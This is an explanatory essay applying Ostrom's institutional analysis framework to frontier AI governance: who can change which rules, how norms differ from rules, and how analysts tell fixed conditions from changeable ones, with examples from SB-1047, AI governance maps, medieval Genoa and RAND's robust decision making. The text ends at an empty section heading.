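# Institutional analysis of frontier AI governance: who can change which rules

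## What is institutional analysis, and when does it treat a rule as given?

Institutional analysis is the study of how rules and the conditions around them shape what people and organisations do. Political scientists and economists developed much of it by studying how communities share fisheries, forests and water supplies, and later applied it to other subjects, including bank regulation and child care. Researchers can use it in artificial intelligence to work out who takes part in a decision such as the release of a new model, which rules bind each participant, and which of those rules each participant could change.

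"Institution" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. In *An Institutional Framework for Policy Analysis and Design*, Polski and Ostrom define it as a widely understood rule, norm or strategy that gives people incentives in recurring situations. An organisation is a set of participants with common goals, together with the institutions that govern how they deal with one another. A company is an organisation, while its rule that two managers must approve every release is an institution. Higher-level institutions also shape organisations. For example, the form of the American public corporation comes from corporate and tax law, which legislators wrote within the limits of the US Constitution.

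Frontier AI means AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. A regulator is a public body with legal power to make or enforce rules that bind frontier developers.

The Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework is one of the most developed versions of the method. Larry Kiser and Elinor Ostrom published an early form of it in 1982. Ostrom's *Understanding Institutional Diversity* (2005) gives the fullest account, and her *Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework* (2011) gives a shorter and simpler one. McGinnis's *The IAD Framework in Action* reconstructs the puzzle that led to her best-known research. Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that the users of a shared resource will ruin it unless a central authority manages it or someone divides it into private plots, yet many shared resources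 have lasted a very long time. Ostrom found that users sometimes write and enforce their own limits, so whether a resource lasted depended partly on who was able to make rules.

### The parts of the framework

Institutional analysis centres on the action situation, a setting in which participants make choices that affect one another. Ostrom describes it using seven elements: the participants, the positions they hold, the actions open to them, the possible outcomes, the control each has over the choice, the information each has, and the costs and benefits. In a meeting about whether to release a model, for example, a change in any of these may change the outcome. The chief executive, the head of testing and the head of sales all attend, but perhaps only the chief executive's position carries the power to release the model. The head of testing may know of a failed test that the others don't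 know about, and the head of sales may lose a bonus if the date slips.

Three groups of factors shape the situation from outside. One is physical and material conditions, which determine what people can do at all, and with what money, labour and technology. Economists in this tradition focus on whether a supplier can keep people from using a good and whether one person's use leaves less for others. An hour on a computing cluster is a private good, because the owner can exclude others and an hour used by one team is unavailable to the rest. A published method for testing models is close to a public good, because anyone may use it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Each developer therefore has a reason to let another pay for inventing it. The other two combinations are toll goods, such as a private club, and common-pool resources, such as a fishery. Elinor and Vincent Ostrom treated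 a good's type as intrinsic to it, but McGinnis (2020), in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*, thinks that new technology and new social understandings can partly change a good's type.

The attributes of the community include its members' values, their trust in one another, and how far they share an understanding of the situation. Polski and Ostrom give the example of American business schools, which teach managers that their first duty is to maximise the company's market value. In a 1996 poll, however, 51 per cent of Americans put employees first and only 17 per cent put shareholders first. An analyst who had spoken only to managers would misjudge how most other people see a company's obligations.

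The last group is the rules in use, the shared and enforced prescriptions about what participants must, must not or may do. Ostrom sorts them into seven types by the element of the action situation they affect.

The analyst moves from the situation to patterns of interaction, meaning what the participants regularly do, and then to the outcomes. Participants and outside observers evaluate those outcomes by criteria such as efficiency, fairness, accountability and durability, which can conflict. Outcomes feed back into the situation because people who dislike them may change their strategy or try to change the rules.

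Ostrom treats the three groups of outside factors as fixed for the purpose of an analysis, while granting that outcomes may slowly alter them. Cole (2017), in *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework*, prefers to call them context rather than "outside" factors, because the results of people's behaviour feed back into all of them. His objection is mostly about the label, but it helps prevent the mistake of concluding that nobody can change a factor because an analyst has held it fixed. Holding a factor fixed is a working assumption, and whether it is safe depends on the time horizon of the analysis. Some factors, known as quasi-parameters, are fixed in the short run, but the behaviour they shape slowly alters them.

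### Why the framework predicts nothing alone

Ostrom distinguishes frameworks, theories and models, which social scientists often treat as interchangeable terms. A framework identifies the factors to examine and the general relations among them. A theory adds assumptions about which factors matter and how people choose. A model makes those assumptions precise enough to derive a result.

A fishery with no limits on entry or catch shows the difference. With the framework alone, an analyst can list the fishers, their boats, the state of the stock and the absence of limits, but cannot predict what will happen. A model adds assumptions. If each fisher acts alone to maximise his own return, and the net benefit of fishing rises with the first fish taken and falls thereafter, the model predicts a race to use up the stock. Ostrom reports that laboratory and field research strongly support this prediction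 where users cannot communicate or change the open-access conditions. When experimenters let participants talk, joint results generally improve. In the field, a few meetings usually achieve little, but repeated meetings help.

The release meeting is also open to rival theories. Managers might maximise expected profit, or they might be fallible learners who also value a reputation for keeping promises. These theories can give opposite forecasts about whether the company will accept a costly delay. Because the framework accommodates both, it cannot be wrong in the way a theory can, and it is fairer to judge it by whether people who use it notice factors they would otherwise have missed.

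### Rules about rules

Suppose an employee at a frontier developer must complete a checklist before she releases a model, and the model fails one of the tests on it. She has no authority to remove the test. A five-member safety committee can rewrite the checklist by majority vote, so it could drop the test the next day. But the committee cannot add a sixth member, because the company's charter determines who sits on it and only the shareholders can amend the charter.

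The checklist is an operational rule, which governs day-to-day decisions. The committee's power to rewrite it comes from a collective-choice rule, which determines who may change operational rules and how. The charter provision is a constitutional rule, which determines who may change collective-choice rules. In Ostrom's account, when people change the rules at one level, the deeper rules stay fixed. Deeper rules are usually harder to change, which makes it easier for people to predict one another's behavior.

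Which rules an analyst treats as fixed depends on the question. To explain why the employee held the model back, the analyst takes the checklist as fixed. To explain why the checklist includes that test, the analyst studies the committee and takes the charter as fixed. To explain who sits on the committee, the analyst studies the shareholders and takes company law as fixed.

For a participant, the distinction depends on authority. A lever is something a named participant can change by its own decision within the period considered. A given is something it cannot change in that period, even if others can or it could do so over a longer period. The checklist is a given for the employee. It is a lever for the committee, but not for any single member, who needs two more votes to change it.

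Polski and Ostrom describe how, before 1994, American banks could not decide for themselves to open branches across state lines. A bank could study the effects, form a position and hire lobbyists, but only legislatures could change the rule. Federal law deferred to the states until Congress passed the Interstate Banking and Branching Efficiency Act of 1994. The Constitution determined what each legislature could decide, since no state may make rules for another, while Congress may bind them all within the limits of their guaranteed rights.

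Daily conduct can also change the deepest rules. Cole's example is Prohibition, the American ban on making, transporting and selling alcohol, which a constitutional amendment imposed from 1920. Compliance was high at first. Then illegal markets grew, criminal gangs fought over them and corrupted the police, and drinking climbed back towards its earlier level. Although constitutional rules are slow to change, this widespread evasion and its consequences led to another amendment that repealed the ban in 1933.

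Ostrom says there is no theoretical reason to limit the levels to three, but she finds three enough for most practical work. People can move between levels without changing their rank or meeting place. For example, when a boss asks an employee how they might do a task differently and they agree on a new way, they have moved from acting under a rule to making one, possibly without noticing.

### What makes a rule a rule

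Institutions differ in how strongly they bind people. To distinguish them, Sue Crawford and Ostrom devised a "grammar of institutions" that divides a statement into up to five parts: who it applies to; whether they must, must not or may act; what the action is; when it applies; and the consequence of not complying (the "or else"). A rule has all five parts. In one of their examples, villagers must not let animals trample the irrigation channels, or else the owner pays a fine. A statement without the "or else" is a norm, like a notice telling users of an office microwave to clean up after themselves. A statement that also lacks the "must" is a shared strategy, such as the habit that whoever placed a telephone call rings back when the line drops.

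The same parts fit statements about AI models, here invented ones:

| Who | Must or may | What | When | Or else | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | (none) | start with the cheapest test | in each round of testing | (none) | Shared strategy |
| The developer | must | hold back a model | if it fails a safety test | (none) | Norm |
| The developer | must | hold back a model | if it fails a safety test | the regulator fines it | Rule |

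A developer that publishes the promise in the middle row has created a norm. If it breaks the promise, critics may attack it and customers may leave. McGinnis does not count these informal sanctions as an "or else", because nobody holds a position that makes them responsible for imposing them. If a legislature later lets a regulator fine developers that break their published promises, the norm becomes a rule, although the wording of the promise stays the same. The regulator's own incentives then matter too. It may face penalties for neglecting its duty, or it may have only its own sense of duty to motivate it.

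A norm can still change behaviour. Crawford and Ostrom represent its force with a "delta parameter", which adds to a person's satisfaction when she follows a norm she has internalised and subtracts from it when she breaks one. In a simple version, *b* is what a manager would gain by breaking the promise and *d* is the total weight she gives to keeping it. She keeps it if *b* < *d*. A rule adds an expected penalty, the probability *p* of a sanction times its size *s*, so she complies if *b* < *d* + *ps*. When *p* is close to zero, the rule restrains her little more than the norm alone.

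Crawford and Ostrom, following the economist John R. Commons, hold that a permission becomes an effective right only when someone else has a duty to respect it. In their example, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 turned Black Americans' bare permission to vote into a right by giving the United States the duty to secure it. Similarly, a charter that says safety staff "may" delay a release gives them little power if nobody has to honour the delay.

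### Rules on paper and rules in use

A rule may be stated in full, including the "or else", and still not affect what people do. Ostrom therefore distinguishes rules on paper from rules in use, which are the ones participants would cite if colleagues asked them to justify their actions. Motorists, for example, know both the posted speed limit and roughly how far above it the police will let them drive. If staff tick an item on the release checklist without running the test, and no one objects, the requirement to run the test is not a rule in use.

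Cole criticises Ostrom for leaving the relation between formal law and working rules largely unexplored. He proposes three possibilities: the law roughly matches the working rule, the law matches it only in combination with social norms, or the two have no evident relation. How common each is remains an open question, and he wants case studies to help answer it. He also concedes that there is no objective minimum level of enforcement for something to count as a rule.

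Finding the rules in use takes time. Drawing on an international forest research programme, Ostrom warns that a structured survey cannot give reliable information about these rules, and that researchers need several discussions with forest users at each site. Someone studying a company from outside may have little beyond its published documents, and does best to treat each written rule as a hypothesis about what staff do.

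### Governance with many centres

Few fields have a single body that makes all the rules. In polycentric governance, several partly independent decision-making centres adjust to one another under some shared rules. Polski and Ostrom count ten competing federal agencies, fifty state banking commissions and fifty state insurance commissions in American financial regulation. Having many regulators is not enough to make a field polycentric. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren argued in 1961 that formally independent authorities form a system only to the extent that they take account of each other, cooperate by agreement, or turn to common bodies to settle conflicts. Whether they do so has to be observed in each case.

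When there are several centres, a rule that one participant must take as given is often one that another can change, and a participant who does badly in one forum may take the question to another. McGinnis warns that, because of these connections, an analyst who imagines changing one rule must also trace the changes that would follow in closely related situations. For example, if the committee in the invented case dropped its test, a regulator that had relied on it might start to require its own.

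## Who takes part in frontier AI governance, and which rules bind them?

When a field has many centres of decision, it is easiest to map by starting from a single decision and working outwards. McGinnis advises analysts to name the outcome they want to explain, write down two or three rival explanations, and pick the action situation that matters most to those explanations before listing the participants, rules and goods involved.

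This map centres on the meeting where a developer decides whether to release a new frontier model. The developer can open the model to everyone, offer it to selected customers, or publish its weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. The people in the meeting work under conditions set elsewhere, such as the law on company boards, the price of computing and the budget for testing. McGinnis calls the settings where these conditions are decided adjacent action situations, and every rule in the release meeting was made in one of them.

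### Seven types of rule in a release decision

Ostrom's *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* matches each of the seven elements of an action situation with a type of rule. The table below applies these types to the release decision. Four of its examples come from the approach to frontier risk that OpenAI published in October 2023. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) summarises that document and notes that parts of it no longer apply, so those rows illustrate the rule types, not OpenAI's current approach. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) discusses the California and Illinois laws in the table.

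| Type of rule | What it determines | Example | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Which positions exist, and how many people hold each | In 2023 OpenAI gave research on frontier risks to a Superalignment team and a Preparedness team | OpenAI, which has since disbanded the Superalignment team |
| Boundary | How people enter or leave a position | In 2023 OpenAI drew outside testers from its own Red Teaming Network | OpenAI |
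| Choice | What the holder of a position must, must not or may do | In 2023 OpenAI's policy was to avoid giving outsiders its models' weights | OpenAI |
| Information | Who must, may or must not tell whom what | California requires developers of generative models to enable watermarks and records of where content came from | California's legislature and governor |
| Aggregation | How several people's decisions combine into one | In Delaware, a majority of directors at a valid meeting decides for the board, unless the company's charter or bylaws require more | Delaware's legislature, for the default; the company, through its charter or bylaws |
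| Scope | Which outcomes the decision can affect | OpenAI's 2023 safety structure covered decisions on deployment, not earlier ones on training | OpenAI |
| Payoff | What costs and benefits follow | Illinois lets people sue companies that unlawfully collect their biometric data, such as face scans | Illinois's legislature and governor |

The OpenAI examples can be rules inside the company, where a manager can discipline an employee who ignores them, but they are norms when they are voluntary promises to outsiders. The Illinois law has an "or else" that works in practice. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had collected billions of images from sites such as Facebook. People sued it under the Illinois law and the privacy laws of several other states, and the case ended in a $50 million settlement. A developer about to release a model trained on people's faces would have to weigh a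 similar cost.

Some of the rule types are easy to confuse. If a charter reserves a board seat for a safety expert, a position rule creates the seat and a boundary rule sets how the expert is appointed. Choice rules concern actions, as in "Testers must spend two weeks on each model." Scope rules concern results, whatever actions lead to them, as in "No release may leave the public able to download the weights."

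Aggregation rules alone can determine the outcome of a dispute. Suppose the chief executive and the head of sales support releasing a model, and the head of testing objects. If each has one vote, the company releases the model under majority rule but not under unanimity. If only the chief executive has a vote, the objection is just advice. The people, test results and bonuses are the same in all three cases. But even a veto would be of little use to the head of testing if an information rule let colleagues withhold the test results from her.

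McGinnis lists the conditions that hold by default when nobody has made a rule of a given type. Everyone holds the same single position and may do anything physically possible. Each person acts independently, and people keep whatever they can obtain and defend. If a developer has no rule on who may publish its weights, anyone who can copy the file can in practice decide to publish them. The default for information is that everyone can know the consequences of what they and others do. This fits frontier AI badly, because developers cannot anticipate every dangerous capability of a new model, even if a rule lets them share all their results.

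The seven types are a checklist for finding rules and do not show which rules are good. Ostrom and her colleagues coded case studies of 44 groups of fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Across studies of shared resources, they found 27 different boundary rules and 112 different choice rules. Ostrom had planned to test statistically which specific rules were associated with success, but she gave up because the rules varied so much from place to place. This is a reason to be cautious about copying one developer's rule to another because it seemed to work for the first.

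### Who decides what

The executives of a frontier developer decide whether and when to release a model, within limits set by the board, which also chooses the chief executive and approves the company's main policies. Safety staff decide how to test the model and what to report, though they may have only an advisory role in the release decision. Any employee can also take a concern outside the company, and legal protection affects how risky that is.

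Investors decide whether to provide money and on what terms, and they may also hold other positions. In 2023 Microsoft was an investor in OpenAI, supplied its computing, and shared a Deployment Safety Board with it. Listing Microsoft only as a supplier would have left out its part in the release decision.

Chip designers and manufacturers decide what to make and whom to sell it to. Cloud providers decide who may rent computing power and when to cut a customer off, although governments can restrict both choices. SB-1047, a California bill on frontier models, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers, assess whether those customers were training a model the bill covered, and shut off their access if necessary.

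Outside evaluators decide which tests to run and how to interpret the results, but they often depend on the developer for access. In 2023, OpenAI's testing relied on its own developers, specialists in fields such as biology and political science, and the testing group now called METR. If a law guaranteed evaluators access, the developer could not refuse it.

Legislatures write statutes, which an executive can usually refuse to sign. California's legislature passed SB-1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Agencies write and enforce detailed regulations within the powers that statutes grant them. Courts decide what laws mean and whether they may stand. Federal courts blocked laws in Hawaii and California on deceptive AI-generated election material because the laws were so broad that they could have deterred parody and satire. Curl and Rozenshtein report that American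 state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and that almost 150 became law.

Foreign governments set the terms on which companies may offer a model in their countries, and can also ask companies to do more than the law requires. The British government proposed five principles before its 2023 AI Safety Summit, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic endorsed them. OpenAI published its approach to frontier risk in response to the government's request for voluntary commitments.

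Deployers are the companies and public bodies that build a model into a product or service. They decide which model to use, what to use it for and which safeguards to add. A government can be both a deployer and a lawmaker, and its interests in the two roles may differ. When the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed in early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance, the government was acting partly as a customer.

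The press decides what to investigate and publish. Members of the public decide which products to use, whom to vote for, and whether to sue, protest or strike. Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike partly over the threat of AI to their work. Each of these decisions can change what the executives expect to gain from a release, though none directly stops it.

### Whose choices the published maps leave open

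In her lecture, Ostrom complained that economists often model people as trapped in a bad situation and then assume that someone outside must impose better rules. She quoted the economist Robert Sugden, who wrote that most modern economic theory describes the world as seen "through the government's eyes". She thought that people's ability to change their situation varies from case to case, and that researchers have to find out how much of it they have. The users of a pasture, for example, are free to talk to each other, unlike two prisoners whom investigators keep apart to stop them agreeing on a story. Published maps of AI governance are drawn from different actors' points of view, and therefore differ in what they treat as changeable.

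Curl and Rozenshtein wrote their map for policymakers, whose main tools are laws. They sort legislation by the harm it addresses (six kinds), the considerations that shape its design (seven), and the participant it targets. The participants fall into seven stages of the industry: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, deployers, supporting platforms and end users. One design consideration is that a rule becomes less precise the further upstream it applies. A limit on chip sales, for instance, would affect harmless models as well as dangerous ones. Another is whether regulation is the right tool at all.

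Curl and Rozenshtein offer the six kinds of harm as illustrations and do not claim that the list is complete or that the kinds are separate. A company that uses AI to charge customers different prices for the same product, for example, may cause economic harm, invade their privacy and discriminate among them. The map leaves out environmental damage and copyright disputes over training data. It also has no separate stage for investors, company boards, foreign governments or the press.

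Even lawmakers cannot change some of the constraints they face. State legislators cannot override the constitutional protection of speech, and no participant can change a mathematical result. For example, researchers have identified at least 21 definitions of fairness for automated decisions, many of them mutually exclusive. A legislature can choose one of these definitions, but it cannot make a system satisfy two that are incompatible.

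*A map to navigate AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes 17 activities and three routes by which a rule can reach the people in a company who build a model. The forum is a discussion site about how to do the most good. The post draws on the experience of its writers and their colleagues, mostly in the European Union, the United States, France and international bodies. It was written while EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act.

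In the government route, lawmakers pass a law, regulators make it more specific, and standards bodies add technical detail within those regulations. Compliance staff then turn the requirements into company procedures, which managers apply to developers. Companies can also agree on a norm or standard among themselves, and employees or investors can form a coalition inside one company to press its leaders to change a policy. The post's examples include the leaders of staff protests at Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to which the company supplied AI.

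The writers rate their confidence in each description. Their confidence is low for industry norms, corporate compliance, coalitions inside companies and policy evaluation, several of which are closely relevant to a release meeting. Their map excludes military uses, trade and supply chains, among other subjects, so it omits chip suppliers and many dealings between governments.

One reader objected that the post underplays the media by showing journalists and artists mainly as people whom companies, governments and campaigns try to influence. The reader pointed to people who had pursued their own agendas, such as the newspaper owner Rupert Murdoch and the footballer Marcus Rashford, who campaigned for free school meals in Britain, but was unsure how large such effects would be for AI. One of the post's writers replied that they had not seen the media influence AI governance much. They thought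 press scandals about Facebook had changed policymakers' views on AI only because advocates kept using them as arguments, and that many policymakers had merely concluded that Facebook was a bad company.

That reply is one person's impression and does not rule out the objection. If advocates needed the scandals to make their case, the journalists who uncovered them had some effect on policy, even though they could not change a law themselves.

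*Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023), a review of published research, offers terms for this kind of indirect effect. It distinguishes an actor's levers from the "pathways to influence" through which others may affect how the actor uses them. A developer's release policy is one of the developer's levers. A senator cannot rewrite that policy, but she may influence it by questioning the chief executive at a public hearing.

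The actors in the review are companies and the people within them, computing suppliers, academics, states, standards bodies, international organisations, civil society, the media and the public. The review also describes "strategic parameters", features of the world that determine which interventions are possible or useful. These include the likely course of AI development, the distribution of computing supply, existing regulation, and people's views of AI and its developers. The review thus treats existing regulation as part of the background, but separately lists governments that could change it as actors.

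Maas estimates that the review covers at best about 70 per cent of the research on many of its questions, and it mostly omits unpublished work. He lists some actors and levers without sources because he found little research on them. A short entry may therefore reflect a lack of research, and is weak evidence of how much power the actor has. He also found more organised research on the problems that AI poses for governance than on concrete proposals.

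### What five proposals take for granted

Narayanan and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), approached the question from the other side. They looked for the conditions that must be true for a proposal to work. They chose five American proposals from 2023 and 2024, each from a different part of the debate:

- OpenAI's approach to frontier risk, from industry.
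- *Zero Trust AI Governance*, by three civil society groups that want government to enforce rules and companies to prove that they comply.
- *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by 24 scholars from universities, think tanks, companies and a law firm.
- SB-1047, the vetoed California bill.
- A framework by four US senators for reducing extreme risks, including biological and nuclear ones.

For each proposal, the researchers asked why, what, who and how to govern, then checked what would have to be true for the answers to fit together. For instance, a proposal that gives auditors a task depends on having auditors who can do it.

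All five proposals depend on some framework or standard for managing risk, and on developers, users and government sharing information. Four assume that government has enough technical talent for jobs such as setting standards. Four also assume that there are enough outside auditors and that they have the access they need. The proposals agree less about which techniques work. Only one, identifying and tracking risks before they cause harm, has support in four proposals. Only SB-1047 assumes that a developer can shut a model down completely and that a cloud provider can fully cut off a customer.

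The proposals also differ over who should be in charge. OpenAI's document covers what OpenAI itself can do, while the other four give most of the oversight to government. But OpenAI was answering a request for voluntary commitments, so its silence about new laws is weak evidence that it regarded the law as fixed. Narayanan and colleagues similarly note that a blank cell in their tables means only that a proposal does not explicitly address an assumption.

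Their method has other limits. They counted an assumption as shared even if only two of the five proposals contained it. The proposals are too few to represent the sectors they come from, and they include little from outside the United States. The researchers also left out the question of when to govern, because the proposals rarely put their steps in order. They therefore could not tell whether a proposal's writers thought a condition already held or expected it to hold later. This distinction matters because a plan that relies on a condition that does not yet hold is incomplete unless it says who will bring it about.

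### A disagreement about auditors

SB-1047 would have required developers to retain an outside auditor to check their compliance with the law, and to send the audit report to California's attorney general. A state agency would have set binding requirements for the audits. The state would therefore have changed both the developer's duty and the audit standard, but the bill took as given the supply of capable auditors it depended on.

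*Frontier AI Regulation* treats the supply of auditors as something governments can increase. It recommends that they encourage the growth of an industry of outside firms to check compliance, and it says auditors need adequate resources and time to do rigorous work. It also discusses mandatory standards and licences, so it does not object to compelling developers. The difference is over what government has to build before it can rely on audits.

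If there are enough competent and independent auditors, a mandate can work at once, and a programme to create them would cause needless delay. If there are too few, some developers will be unable to comply and others will buy weak audits. Narayanan and colleagues cite research that found that some auditors lacked independence and some audit standards had a poorly defined scope. This research supports the scholars' caution, but it does not show how many audits existing firms could have carried out under SB-1047.

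A supporter of the bill could answer that a legal duty to buy audits creates demand, and that new firms will enter the market to meet it. Whether that works depends on whether firms have time to train auditors and arrange their access to models before the duty begins. Six months might be too short for the mandate to increase the supply of auditors, but five years might be long enough.

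## How can a fixed condition be told from one that only looks fixed?

Whether a condition counts as fixed depends on the period considered, who is acting, and which procedure they use. A shortage of auditors may count as fixed over a short period but not a long one. The release checklist in the invented company bound the employee but not the safety committee. If two members of that committee own most of the company's shares, they can add a seat by amending the charter at a shareholders' meeting, but they cannot add one at a committee meeting.

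A claim that a condition is "given" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a participant, a period and a procedure. Social scientists have still tried to identify fixed conditions in general, using different criteria: how slowly a condition changes, whether people's behaviour alters it, and whether the decision maker controls it.

### Sorting institutions by speed

The economist Williamson (2000), in *The New Institutional Economics*, sorts institutions into four levels by how quickly they change.

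| Level | What belongs there | Time scale of change |
|---|---|---|
| Social embeddedness | Customs, traditions, norms, religion | Centuries or millennia |
| Institutional environment | Constitutions, laws, property rights | Decades or centuries |
| Governance | Contracts, and the way firms organise their dealings | A year to a decade |
| Resource allocation | Prices and quantities | More or less continuous |

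Each level constrains the one below it. Lower levels also affect higher ones, but Williamson mostly leaves these effects out. He reports that most institutional economists take the top level as given, and admits that he cannot explain why customs have such a lasting hold. He conjectures that most arose without much deliberate choice and persist because they are useful, people attach symbolic value to them, or other institutions depend on them. At the governance level, people reconsider their arrangements at intervals, often when a contract expires or equipment needs replacing. A developer's agreement with an outside testing firm would belong at this level.

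Crises can speed up institutional change by opening rare opportunities for broad reform. Williamson's examples include civil wars, military occupations and a financial crisis in New Zealand. He adds that such reforms often fail, partly because people understand institutions poorly. Without a crisis, major change is slow. He wrote that the European Union was still in an early stage of development after fifty years.

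These time scales are rough, and they describe major changes in whole classes of institution. Individual rules can change much faster. Prohibition lasted only from 1920 to 1933, and American states passed almost 150 AI laws in 2025. An analyst who assumes that a rule will last for decades because it is a statute will often be wrong.

How quickly a rule can change is also separate from its level in Ostrom's scheme, which has three levels of rules based on who may change what. A company charter is a constitutional rule for the company, but it would probably fall under governance in Williamson's scheme, and shareholders might amend it within a year. Technology has no level of its own, and Williamson says economists still need a way to study technical and organisational innovation together.

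### Conditions that behaviour slowly alters

*A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (Greif and Laitin, 2004) centers on the upward effects that Williamson leaves out. It starts from a puzzle in game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. Game theorists explain why an institution lasts by showing that it is self-enforcing, meaning that each person does best by following it as long as the others do. But if nobody gains by deviating, it seems that an institution can change only when something outside it changes.

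Their solution is the quasi-parameter. An ordinary parameter is a condition that the institution does not affect. A quasi-parameter, such as a city's wealth or its residents' loyalties, gradually shifts as people live under the institution, but a small shift does not immediately change what they do. People may not notice the shift, or may think it unimportant. Even those who notice may carry on as before because they expect everyone else to. An analyst can therefore treat the quasi-parameter as fixed when asking whether an institution will last another year, but not when asking whether it will last a century.

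Let *q* be the quasi-parameter and *F*(*q*) the set of outside situations in which people still do best by following the institution. The institution holds while the actual situation is in *F*(*q*). It is self-reinforcing if life under it changes *q* so that *F*(*q*) grows, and self-undermining if *F*(*q*) shrinks. A self-undermining institution can look stable until it fails under a shock that it would once have survived.

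An institution can reinforce itself even as it benefits each person less. Greif and Laitin argue that a successful state pension lengthens lives and gives people less reason to have children. The population ages, so each person can expect less from the scheme. But older voters also make up more of the electorate, so political support for the pension grows.

Their main historical example compares two Italian trading cities. Genoa's residents formed a self-governing commune in about 1096, run by consuls from the leading clans. Each of the two main clans expected the other to seize the city if it could, and each held back because the other was strong. This peace allowed trade to grow, which made the city more worth seizing. The clans bought and fortified land, built networks of clients, and taught their members to avenge insults to the clan.

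From 1154, Emperor Frederick Barbarossa tried to regain control of northern Italy, and the threat kept Genoa's clans working together while the city grew richer still. In 1164, civil wars in Germany drew him away. Genoa had been at peace without such a threat before 1154, but now it fell into a long civil war.

A simplified inequality shows how the same outside situation could lead to peace at one time and fighting at another. Suppose a clan has a probability *p* of winning if it attacks, and would gain *W* more by ruling alone than by sharing power. Fighting would lose it *c*, plus a further *t* if there is an outside threat, because a divided city is easy to conquer. The clan keeps the peace if *pW* < *c* + *t*. With invented numbers, let *p* be one half and *c* be 6. At first *W* is 10 and there is no threat, so the expected gain is 5, the loss is 6, and the clan keeps the peace. Under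 the emperor's threat, *t* is 6 and *W* rises to 20, so the expected gain is 10, the loss is 12, and the clan still keeps the peace. When the threat disappears, *W* stays at 20 but the loss falls back to 6, so the clan attacks.

In 1194 a later emperor, who needed Genoa's navy, pressed the clans to accept a new arrangement in which the city each year hired an outsider, the podestà, to govern with soldiers and judges he brought with him. He received much of his pay at the end of a successful term, and a clan that had seized power would have had no reason to pay him, so his threat to side against any attacker was believable. The arrangement restored order for a time but eventually collapsed. The clans had gone on arming. By the fifteenth century about 30 clan-like alliances dominated the city, and the residents outside the nobility had become a political faction of their own.

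Venice's clans had also long fought over the office of Doge, the city's ruler. From 1032 the Venetians limited the Doge's powers, and from 1172 he could not act against his councillors' advice. They chose him through a series of lotteries and committees, with no more than one member of a family on each committee. Officials served short terms, and the important clans all received a share of the gains from government. Each clan therefore had a reason to join the others against any clan that tried to seize power, and little reason to fortify its houses. As loyalty to the clans weakened, the system could withstand more strain.

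The two cities are a small sample, and they did not start out the same. Greif and Laitin suggest that Venice probably had a more equal distribution of wealth and military strength among its clans, and a series of able leaders. Some of its later stability may come from those advantages. The comparison within Genoa is stronger evidence, because the same city reacted very differently to the absence of an imperial threat before 1154 and after 1164.

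Identifying a quasi-parameter in advance is harder. Greif and Laitin try to do this with ethnic divisions, which many researchers treat as fixed when they study conflict. In Nigeria, federal oil money went to the states, which gave small groups a reason to demand states of their own. The number of states had grown from 12 to 36 by 1996, and Greif and Laitin expected ethnic politics to persist. In Estonia, they expected Russian speakers to assimilate gradually because Estonians had higher status. Because these were projections from trends, they support the theory less strongly than the history of Genoa does. *Institutions, Organizations, and Interests* raises a related problem with Greif's approach, which captures how rules and organisations shape each other but loses some of the empirical clarity of a simpler definition of institutions.

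### Testing a policy against many futures

Planners cannot wait a century to learn which conditions were stable. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, describe a way to choose policies without predicting the future. They sort the information into four groups, known by the letters XLRM:

- **X, exogenous uncertainties:** factors outside the decision makers' control that may determine whether a policy succeeds.
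- **L, policy levers:** actions the decision makers could take in the near term.
- **R, relationships:** the ways in which levers and uncertainties may combine to produce results, usually written as a computer model.
- **M, measures:** the standards by which the people concerned judge the results.

The method suits what Lempert and colleagues call deep uncertainty. This exists when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely different conditions are, or how to value the outcomes. Robust decision making looks for a policy that does reasonably well across many plausible futures, compared with the alternatives. The comparison uses "regret", the gap between a policy's result in some future and the best result that any available policy could achieve there. If *V*(*s*, *f*) is the value of strategy *s* in future *f*, then

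regret(*s*, *f*) = max *V*(*s*′, *f*) − *V*(*s*, *f*),

where the maximum is over all the strategies *s*′ under comparison. Each measure of success gives its own values and so its own regret.

Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century. Their model divided the world into a rich North and a poorer South, with 43 uncertain inputs. They began with 16 fixed strategies, each of which sped up the fall in pollution per unit of output by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points a year in each region. A strategy that added one point in both regions looked good if they counted only income and life expectancy in the North. When they counted the whole world and the environment, it failed badly in futures where the economy grew faster than pollution per unit of output fell. A much more aggressive strategy did well in those futures, but wasted money in futures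 where the problem would largely have gone away without it. Each of the 16 strategies failed badly in some future on at least one measure.

The researchers then tried strategies that adapt. One required pollution per unit of output to fall as fast as the economy grew from 2010 onward, and adjusted policy each year to meet that target. A computer search for the strategy's worst case found a future in which the South could have grown very quickly, but cutting pollution there cost about ten times as much as in the past. In that future, the strategy scored −7 per cent a year on the global environmental measure and the best alternative scored 6, so its regret was 13 points.

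Lempert and colleagues responded by adding a "safety valve" that relaxed the target whenever the annual cost exceeded 1 per cent of a region's GDP. This version did better but still failed in some futures. They calculated how likely a person would have to consider those futures before preferring a different strategy, rather than trying to guess the likelihood themselves. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes the same device for climate policy, as a way to cut emissions without letting the cost rise too far.

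Lempert and colleagues offered the exercise as a demonstration and drew no policy recommendations from it. Their model did not include how one region's policy choices might affect the other's. That would be a serious omission in AI governance, where governments and companies watch each other closely.

### Where the accounts conflict

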